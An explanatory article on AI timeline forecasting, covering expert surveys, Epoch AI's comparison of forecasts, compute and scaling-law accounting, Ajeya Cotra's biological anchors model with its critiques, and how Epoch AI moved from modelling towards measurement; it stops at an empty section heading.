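# From asking when AGI arrives to measuring compute, data and algorithms in AI forecasting

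## Arrival dates and the inputs to AI progress

AI forecasting tries to estimate how fast artificial intelligence will improve and when it will reach particular levels of ability. The question that has received the most attention is when machines will match people in all areas. To answer it, forecasters have polled AI researchers, pooled the judgements of people with good prediction records, and built mathematical models. From about 2020, specialist groups began to focus much of their effort on measuring the inputs to AI progress: the computation used to train systems, the chips that supply it, money, data and the quality of algorithms. People disagree about how much these measurements help predict when human-level AI will arrive, and the debate is hard to follow without a few definitions, some of which are difficult to make precise.

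### What the dates refer to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Transformative AI (TAI) means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Either could arrive without the other. A human-level system might change little for years if it were very expensive to run, and a collection of narrow systems might transform the economy even if none of them were general.

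AGI itself has no settled meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American policy institute RAND, treats it as a family of related concepts. Its working definition is a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Economically valuable work includes plumbing, which few people would call a cognitive task, so the choice between "economically valuable work" and "cognitive tasks" decides whether AGI requires capable robots. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, requires a system to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

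A direct timeline estimate is a date or probability for the arrival of AGI or TAI that comes from asking people or from the forecaster's own judgement, and is not derived from measured inputs. It is usually given as a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. Such estimates remain in demand. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the spring 2026 wave of a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and high-performing forecasters.

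### One survey, two questions

The best-known direct estimates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues and includes two questions that seem to be about the same event.

One asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asks about "full automation of labour" (FAOL), which exists when every occupation is fully automatable, again by machines that are better and cheaper than people. In both cases the instructions tell respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility and not adoption. The years by which the combined answers reach a 50%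 chance are these:

| Answers collected | Respondents to the survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the first FAOL figure as 122 years from the survey. The 2022 and 2023 rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2022 HLMI date also appears as 2059 because small changes to the code and data cleaning later shifted it by a year. The last row comes second-hand from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

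An occupation is, on most readings, a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could remain unautomated for another half century or more. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates surprising and say they do not know its cause, but they list some possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL respondents first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through concrete cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or estimated when occupations would be automated rather than when they could be, despite the instruction.

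Sarma and colleagues make that last mistake when they describe the FAOL question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, even though its wording rules out a deployment requirement. Language models drafted most of their text, and the human authors then checked it. If this mistake can appear in a careful study of forecasting, busy researchers filling in a questionnaire can probably make it too.

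The dates also moved oddly between rounds. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 26 years later. A single change of mind about AI would not easily explain both shifts.

The format of the HLMI question also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents received fixed years and estimated probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"), while the other half received fixed probabilities and estimated years. In 2023 the fixed-years group put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057, and the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away, in 2040, although both groups had the same definition of HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

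Analysts derive the published date indirectly from the survey answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points (a gamma distribution, which allows a long tail of late dates), average the curves, and take the year at which the average crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

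The survey is still useful. Its wording stays the same from round to round, so a change in the answers to one question is better evidence than the answers in any single round. The 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 looks like a real change of opinion. Grace's team widened the pool from two publication venues to six in 2023, but they found no notable effect on the answers. But according to Portfolio, about 10% of those invited to the latest round answered, and the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less and less at the venues the sample is drawn from.

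### How far the methods disagreed in 2023

Surveys are only one way to get a date. In January 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on trends in AI, reviewed the influential forecasts of the time and put them side by side. Five of them show the spread:

| Forecast | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 2043 |
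| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 2052 |
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | after 2100 |

This figure combined predictions from 314 users of the forecasting website Metaculus in October 2022. Eight members of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records in prediction contests, took part. Biological anchors, a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, uses the computation it took to produce intelligence in nature to estimate how much AI will need, then estimates when someone could afford it.

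Semi-informative priors, by Tom Davidson, sets aside almost all detailed knowledge of AI. It treats the history of the field as a run of failed attempts and estimates the chance that the next one succeeds. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has failed to happen in n trials has a 1/(n+2) chance of happening on the next. With one trial a year from 1956, the conventional birth of the field, to 2020, the chance for the following year is 1/66, or about 1.5%. But Laplace's rule also gives the first attempt a 50% chance, which is absurd for AI in 1956, so Davidson uses a family of similar rules with more sensible starting values. He also varies the start date and what counts as a trial (a calendar year, say, or a year of one researcher's work).

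Epoch AI's reviewers divided the forecasts into those derived from an explicit model and those based on judgement, then combined the forecasts in each group, weighting them by how much Epoch staff trusted each one. The combined median was 2089 for the models, including three not shown here, and 2045 for the judgement-based forecasts. The reviewers warned that these dates depend heavily on the weights and even more on the averaging method, which differed between the two groups. They were most inclined to trust biological anchors among the models and Samotsvety among the judgement-based forecasts, and the medians of those two are nine years apart.

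Some of the disagreement is about method. Models that project current trends gave earlier dates than models that rely on long-run base rates, because the latter give a large probability to AGI needing breakthroughs that nobody has yet imagined. But the forecasts also differ in what they are dating. Samotsvety's forecasters were dating a machine that could pass for human under hostile questioning, measured against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. The AI Impacts row gives the survey's HLMI answer. If the reviewers had used its FAOL answer, the row would have shown 2164, and the AI researchers would have looked like the sceptics of the group, alongside Davidson.

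These opinions are from the end of 2022 and are now outdated. According to Sarma and colleagues, by early 2026 the central estimates from prediction markets and computation-based models were in the 2030s.

### Counting the inputs

Unlike the other forecasts in the table, Biological anchors depends on a physical quantity, the amount of computation a developer can use.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model learns by processing a lot of text and adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The total number of FLOP this takes is the model's training compute. Because these totals are very large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is two OOMs more than 10^24. A doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double.

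Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a 2026 method matches a 2022 system with a fifth of the compute, efficiency has improved fivefold. Forecasters also call this improvement software progress, which is perhaps the better name, since Epoch AI argues in its newsletter *Gradient Updates* that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. It is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with that year's methods.

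These quantities fit together in an accounting identity:

**spending × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gain = effective compute**

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory spends $10 million on a training run in the base year, and each dollar buys 10^17 FLOP. Training compute is 10^24 FLOP, and effective compute is the same because this is the base year. Four years later, the laboratory spends $100 million, a dollar buys twice as much computation, and the methods are five times as efficient. Training compute has risen to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and effective compute to 10^26.

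Effective compute has grown a hundredfold, with spending contributing a factor of 10, cheaper computation a factor of 2 and efficiency a factor of 5. In orders of magnitude, these contributions are 1, 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 2. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so over 48 months the doubling time is a little over 7 months. Suppose the laboratory then reaches the limit of what its investors will pay, and spending stays at $100 million for the next four years while the other two factors grow as before. Effective compute would rise only tenfold, and its doubling time would lengthen to more than 14 months. Forecasters should track the three factors separately because extrapolating the total alone would miss this slowdown.

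The identity is true by definition, just as distance is speed multiplied by time, and it can't show what a model will be able to do. It also uses a single number for the efficiency gain, although the gain can depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. So when spending goes up, part of what an analyst records as better software may be a result of using more compute.

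The identity has no separate term for researchers' effort, which enters only through efficiency. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computation, work on datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Halving the fall in computing costs had the largest estimated effect, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the smallest, but the differences were modest and respondents disagreed widely. So many answered exactly 0% or 100% that the survey team suspected they had misunderstood the question.

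### What scaling laws predict

Apart from general experience, people expect more compute to produce better AI because of findings known as scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute.

During training, a language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its prediction error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half has an error of 0.69, and one that gave it a probability of one eighth has an error of 2.08. The model's loss is the average of this error over a large body of text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

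Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss follows a power law, falling as models grow and train on more text with more compute. In its simplest form, the law is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to their results. On logarithmic scales, it is a straight line. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. Returns diminish steeply but at a steady rate, so a developer can train several small models, draw the line and estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it.

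A line fitted under one training recipe can mislead once the recipe changes. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how best to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. They concluded that the two should grow in about equal proportion and that the large models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Developers who followed this advice got a lower loss from the same compute, which the accounting identity counts as an efficiency gain.

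Sarma and colleagues describe regularities in how "model capabilities scale with computational resources". The two papers fitted curves to something more specific, loss, which is an average over every kind of text. When loss drops by a few per cent, the model may have become better at arithmetic or at guessing the endings of common phrases, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which. Grace's respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 an AI system could build a payment processing site from scratch, a task it would either pass or fail. Someone who knew the training compute of a 2028 model could read its expected loss off the curve, but would need other evidence to know whether it could build the site.

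## The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra built the biological anchors model for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. The foundation wanted to know whether TAI had a realistic chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, it would spend more on AI and could direct its grants to existing laboratories and methods. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), estimates how much compute a developer would need to train TAI with the methods of 2020, and when one could afford it.

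Earlier forecasters had also compared computers with brains. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 FLOP per second, extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted human-level AI by 2010. By 2008 computers had the power he had projected for 2010, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), but human-level AI did not follow. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that it would come in 2023. These forecasters asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap. Cotra told Filan, in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that they had underestimated the resources needed to find the right program. For a neural network, finding the program means training, which takes vastly more computation than running the finished model for a few seconds.

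Cotra defines TAI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles in about two and a half years instead of 25. To estimate its cost, she imagines a single trained model, with many copies working across the economy, and asks when someone could afford to train it. She told Filan that TAI could come sooner if a collection of specialised systems transformed the economy first. It could come later if developers had enough compute but lacked the data or simulated environments to train on.

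### From the brain to a training run

Cotra starts by estimating how much computation the brain performs. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each one fires about once a second. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy, counted each firing as one to ten FLOP. That gives a central estimate of about 10^15 FLOP per second, within a range from 10^13 to 10^17. Someone who thinks neurons do a lot of hidden computation would choose a higher figure.

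She then asked how large an artificial model would have to be to do comparable work. Engineered devices are often worse than their evolved counterparts. Cameras, for example, capture less detail than eyes and take more energy to manufacture. Cotra thought that AI designs might be about a hundred times less efficient than the brain, but that a model could be about ten times less capable than the brain and still transform the economy. She therefore settled on a model ten times the size of the brain, running at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person would process in one second, such as three or four words of text. She estimated that this model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, based on the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks.

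The cost of training it depends on how many examples it must learn from and how long each example lasts:

**training compute = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples**

Cotra took the number of examples from scaling research. For a smaller model, meant to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does, she used 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. She gave the model 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, which puts it between a bee and a mouse, and assumed that each example, one attempt at learning a new game, lasts an hour. The formula gives about 6.5 × 10^10 examples, and multiplying by 3,600 seconds and 10^11 FLOP gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (She wrote 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but her total matches 3 × 10^9.) At 2020 prices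 this would have cost $200 million, which she thought explained why nobody had done it.

She calls the length of an example the effective horizon length, and it was her biggest source of uncertainty. A language model predicts the next word and gets feedback immediately, while a model playing the strategy video game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before it gets feedback on whether it won. The more activity it takes to tell a good attempt from a bad one, the more compute each example requires.

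Cotra's reason to expect long horizons was that a model that transformed the economy would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job. Evolution selected animals for efficient learning over generations lasting months or years, so it might take equally long episodes to tell which of two models learns better. But people could give a model feedback before the final result is known, or break a long task into short ones. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a head of Open Philanthropy when Cotra's report came out, gives the example of an essay, which a model might write well after learning only to add a good next sentence.

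In one of Cotra's calculations, a fifth of the training examples last one second, a fifth of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on, up to examples lasting about 32 years. The average example then lasts 4.4 years. If the fraction is four fifths instead, the average falls to 15 minutes. Compute rises in proportion to the average length, so changing this one guessed fraction changes the compute requirement by a factor of more than 100,000.

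### Six anchors

Cotra didn't choose one horizon. She used three, with typical lengths of about half a minute, nine hours and a year, and added three estimates that rely on biology in other ways:

| Anchor | How Cotra derives it | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, then adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
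| Genome | Brain-scale computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than evolution used | not estimated | 10% |

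The lifetime anchor treats childhood and youth as a training run. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. That is only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft system, which cost around $1 million to train. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold, partly because existing models needed far more experience than a person does, and partly because babies may be born with useful assumptions about faces, language and physics.

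For the evolution anchor, she assumed that our ancestors were on average as simple as nematodes, which are tiny worms. If about 10^21 of them were alive at any moment and each performed 10^4 FLOP per second, they would have performed 10^41 FLOP in total over 10^16 seconds. She thought researchers could probably improve on evolution, because evolution did not optimize population sizes to save computation and survival is a noisy test of intelligence.

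The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched among genomes of about 750 megabytes, not among all possible brains. Researchers might likewise be able to train a small set of parameters that expands into a large model. Cotra was sceptical because, if this worked, teaching a model to learn video games would have cost only two or three million dollars, and researchers had tried to do that without much success.

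She then adjusted all six anchors, reasoning that if AlphaStar's level of compute were enough for TAI, some company would probably have built TAI already and made a fortune. She set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions at higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to the 10^28 in the table.

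Cotra chose the weights by judgment, not by experiment. She told Filan that assigning them was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and that most of her critics objected to the weights rather than the anchors. When she gave every anchor equal weight, the median date hardly moved, but the chance of TAI within five or ten years changed considerably. Open Philanthropy cared most about the possibility of early arrival.

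The model combines the anchors into one probability distribution for the requirement. The distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude because each anchor has a wide range around its median in the table.

### When a developer could pay

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^34 FLOP would have cost $100 quadrillion. Cotra expected trends in the three factors of the accounting identity for effective compute to make such runs affordable.

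She projected that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. This ceiling has a near precedent in the Manhattan Project, which took about half a per cent of American GDP at its peak. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years and to level off after falling by a factor of a million. Prices had recently been halving only every three to four years, but she gave weight to the longer historical trend and to promising new chips.

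For algorithmic efficiency, Cotra began with a study of image-recognition systems in which the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, because researchers find it easier to improve a system on one clear benchmark than on everything TAI would need. She also set a limit on the total gain for each anchor.

For each year, the model compares the compute a developer could afford with the distribution of compute requirements, lowered to reflect better algorithms. The probability that TAI is possible by that year is the share of the distribution that is affordable. Cotra gave a 10% chance that even evolution's compute would be too little, and in those cases she assumed no chance of TAI this century. The result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050, then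 moved it to 2040 in August 2022.

According to Karnofsky, Cotra thought the model was likely to put too much probability on the next few years and too little on dates more than 50 years away. In the near term, a developer with enough money might still run into obstacles the model leaves out, such as regulation. Over many decades, researchers would probably find routes to TAI that don't require one very large training run.

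### A simplified calculation

Someone can reproduce the core of the model with three numbers. The following example is illustrative and is not one of Cotra's forecasts. Suppose that TAI needs 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods, that the largest training run in 2020 used 10^23, and that effective compute grows 3.6-fold each year, which is the rate that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes to Cotra's forecast. The gap is 11 orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6× a year closes about 0.56 of an order of magnitude annually, so:

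**11 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 20 years**

TAI would become affordable in about 2040. If it required a thousand times more compute, the date would be only about five years later. The lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP gives a date of 2029, and the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP gives 2052. These two estimates differ by a factor of ten trillion, but their dates are only 23 years apart because steady exponential growth turns huge ratios into modest differences in time.

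The date also depends heavily on the growth rate. Cotra's projections for the years after 2025 imply growth of about 2.5× a year. At that pace, the same 11 orders of magnitude take about 28 years, which puts the date at 2048. Her full model gives later dates than the example partly because growth slows in this way, and partly because spending eventually reaches its ceiling and the model assigns some probability to requirements that nobody can meet.

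This also helps explain why four of the six anchors, including two of the strangest, gave dates within 20 years of 2050. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says this agreement made him nervous because most of the numbers behind the anchors were rough guesses. To test the model, he dropped the genome anchor, weighted the other five equally, cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes moved the date in opposite directions, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks.

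Using other forecasters' growth rates produced a larger shift. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the model with predictions of hardware prices, spending and efficiency from superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) who took part in a 2022 tournament. With their predictions and Cotra's anchors, the model gave a 35% chance of TAI by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100.

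### What Cotra could measure

Analysts can estimate the growth rates by looking up chip prices, estimating what companies spent on training runs, and retraining old systems with new methods to see how much compute the new methods save. Projecting these rates for decades is risky, but forecasters can check their projections against new data each year.

Nobody can observe how much compute transformative AI needs until someone builds it, and even then the figure will apply to the methods used at the time, not those of 2020. Better neuroscience could narrow the estimate of the brain's FLOP per second, and experiments could show whether skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. But no measurement can establish that the brain is the right comparison for a transformative model.

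Cotra defends the comparison by arguing that the alternatives are worse. She told Filan that many people forecast AI by looking at how impressive it was 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today, and extending the line. They disagree about what the vertical axis should show. One person looks at the share of jobs automated, finds almost none, and concludes that AGI is a thousand years away. Another sees that machines can handle images, sound and language, and concludes that someone only has to combine these abilities. She thought anchors made the axis "at least a little bit more measurable" and narrowed her own uncertainty to between 10 and 80 years. That is a fair argument for measuring progress in FLOP rather than by impressions, but it doesn't show that any of the six anchors is in the right place.

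Cotra devoted much of her research to the half of the model that nobody can observe. Of its four main components, she wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress", and later data showed that she had badly underestimated it. She also called her hardware forecasts the ones most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because semiconductor specialists publish detailed forecasts that she had not read. These gaps are reasonable in a draft meant to invite comments, but several weeks of work on the growth rates might have improved the forecast date more than the same effort spent on biological estimates, such as those involving nematodes.

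### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research who expected AGI well before 2050, attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that the compute a brain uses gives almost no information about the compute an AI would need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. In Yudkowsky's view, brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and forecasters compare them only because they know so little about how either would produce intelligence.

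A defender of the anchors can accept much of this. Cotra didn't assume that AI would copy the brain, and she spread her estimates over many orders of magnitude because the comparison is so loose. Karnofsky replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions about how people will build TAI that the report doesn't make. But the centre of Cotra's distribution still depends on the comparison with the brain, and if that comparison carries no information, widening the distribution doesn't fix the problem.

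Yudkowsky also objected to how the model represents new ideas. Cotra treats better algorithms as a steady reduction in the compute needed for a fixed result. Yudkowsky thought that whoever builds AGI will probably use an approach that works differently, and that lowering the compute estimate for the present approach can't account for this. He argued that if algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006, researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute should have been able to match the AI of 2021, which he thought plainly false.

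Several people answered him on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded. Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to both sides, argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, and that researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, and that new algorithms matter mainly because they extend that range. Consistent with this, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute.

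Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, offered evidence from chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of a thousand. Hardware mattered more by that measure, but he noted that software mattered more for reaching 2015-level chess, because nobody can practically scale the old programs up that far. Which comparison suits TAI depends on whether 2020 methods would get there with enough compute, which Yudkowsky and Cotra disagreed about. In 2026, Alexander judged in Astral Codex Ten that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had yet happened and that progress had come largely from scaling up compute. That counts in favour of Cotra's method, though Yudkowsky was closer on the date.

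His last complaint was about the date. Cotra's 2020 model gave 2052, which is close to Platt's law, a saying that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Matthew Barnett tested the saying on a collection of past forecasts. The fit was poor for the full set and better once he removed predictions later than 2100, a step he admitted was arbitrary. Cotra's 2022 median doesn't fit the saying well, because it was only 18 years away. A suspicious date is a reason to check a model's inputs, but it can't show which of them is wrong.

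### Moore's law and the upper bound

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate anchors obscure the model's reliance on a simple assumption, that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law here means the steady fall in the price of computation, though strictly it concerns the number of transistors on a chip. If the price keeps falling for long enough, someone will be able to afford almost any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution.

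Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful because it calculates when compute will be sufficient if hardware keeps improving. A rough calculation from Cotra's figures shows how much she relies on that improvement. At 3% annual growth, 1% of American GDP would be about $2 trillion in 2100. At 2020 compute prices, this would buy 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is less than the median requirement of every anchor except the lifetime one. Better algorithms could cover some of the gap. If they halved the compute required every two to three years, they might close it for the medium-horizon anchor in about four decades. But most of the dates would move considerably later. Nostalgebraist was therefore right that the forecast depends heavily on hardware improvement, although the anchors still determine how much compute is enough.

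Nostalgebraist also criticised the forecast of algorithmic progress as thin and said Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander thought this more general criticism had held up better than the one about Moore's law, since algorithmic progress turned out to be the most important parameter.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the weaknesses that critics have pointed out but explains why he still finds the model useful. He takes the anchors to show that certain extreme amounts of compute are likely to become available this century, not to identify the year in which TAI will arrive. If a developer could perform as much computation as evolution did, it would be hard to feel confident that TAI was still impossible, whatever is special about human brains. Karnofsky considers this threshold very conservative because machine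 learning already makes progress much faster than natural selection does.

Yudkowsky's point about the brain is a weaker objection to this use of the anchors than to a median date, because an upper bound requires only that AI researchers can do at least as well as evolution did, not that AI uses computation as the brain does. nostalgebraist's point is a stronger objection. Even if hardware became cheaper by Cotra's full six orders of magnitude, $2 trillion would buy about 2 × 10^35 FLOP in 2100, so better algorithms would have to supply more than five further orders of magnitude to match the evolution anchor. The bound also doesn't answer Open Philanthropy's original question. A developer who will probably be able to afford TAI by 2100 might be able to afford it in 2035 or in 2085, and a forecaster still needs the requirement and the growth rates to choose between those dates.

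## Why forecasting groups turned to measurement

Open Philanthropy wanted a date for TAI so that it could plan its grants. In 2016 Karnofsky had written that TAI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and the foundation was already acting on that estimate when Cotra began her report. She told Filan that if she had found no plausible route to TAI within 30 years, the foundation would have put more into slow-acting work, such as supporting high-school students, and talked much less about AI. Instead, as Cotra recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), her model gave roughly a 15% chance by 2036, close to her overall view at the time.

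Cotra's report was one of three related reports. Joe Carlsmith's study of the brain's computation, which supplied her central figure, came out in August 2020. Her draft followed in September, and Davidson's report on semi-informative priors came out in March 2021. Cotra made her draft public partly so that people outside the foundation could build on it, and much of the later work started with people filling in a spreadsheet.

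### Volunteers and a dataset

In 2018 two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the training compute of about 15 AI systems and found that it was doubling every 3.4 months. Forecasters quoted this figure widely, although it came from very few systems.

In June 2021, before Epoch AI was founded, Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published a larger dataset, which recorded the number of parameters in 139 machine learning systems built since 1952. In the accompanying article, *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, they explained that they chose parameters partly because papers usually report them. They acknowledged that their selection favoured academic papers, papers in English and systems they found interesting. They offered readers $5 for each mistake found or system added, up to $600 in total. Sevilla also advertised for volunteers to attend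 weekly meetings, read assigned papers and enter the details in the spreadsheet.

Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer, spent about 300 hours that summer studying compute on a fellowship at Stanford. In his series *Transformative AI and Compute* he concluded that missing data was limiting the field. Developers rarely published how much compute they had used or what they had spent, which made it hard to estimate algorithmic efficiency or build better forecasting models. The volunteers turned to training compute next. By February 2022, when they published the work described in Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), they had estimates for more than 120 systems and found that training compute was doubling about every six months.

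### Epoch's two missions

Sevilla, Villalobos, Heim and four others founded Epoch, now called Epoch AI, in April 2022. In their launch statement, they described its mission as clarifying "when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed". They planned to collect data on trends in machine learning and extrapolate them, and to use economics and statistics to build quantitative models that predict when advanced AI would arrive.

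Modelling and measurement were supposed to help each other. A model like Cotra's needs an estimate of how quickly computation gets cheaper, which researchers studying trends can supply. The model in turn shows which estimates matter. If changing the price of computation barely moves the forecast date but changing the rate of algorithmic progress moves it by ten years, researchers should measure algorithmic progress next. Anson Ho, one of the founders, began by writing explanations of Cotra's and Davidson's models, so the new organisation's work started out close to the reports Open Philanthropy had paid for.

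Open Philanthropy gave Epoch its first major grant, $1,960,000, in June 2022 (*Epoch — General Support*, 2022). Rethink Priorities, a research charity, handled the administration. When Epoch next sought funding, in 2023, it had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees, and still described itself as a group forecasting the development of transformative AI.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had changed how it described its mission. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla gives the mission as "improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI", with no mention of transformative AI or when it will arrive. An organisation can improve public understanding without predicting an arrival date that may turn out to be wrong by decades. The 2022 statement was aimed at grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers making decisions about AI strategy, and Sevilla now also wanted to reach journalists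 and AI developers.

Epoch's publications also changed. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) counted 38 short data analyses and 40 newsletter issues, far more than the year before, and 14 reports and papers, 30% fewer. It still builds models, including GATE, released that year, which simulates how investment in AI could lead to automation, economic growth and further investment. But in its plans for 2026, Epoch describes data collection as the backbone of its work.

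Epoch's present account of its history makes the change look smaller than it was. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that it began as an effort to organise data on AI models, and Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* describes volunteers who wanted more rigour in place of "hype and vibes". Both accounts fit what the volunteers did in 2021. But the 2022 launch statement gave equal weight to the data and to models of when transformative AI would arrive, and because it was written at the time, it is better evidence of the founders' intentions than a later summary.

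### The reasons the forecasters gave

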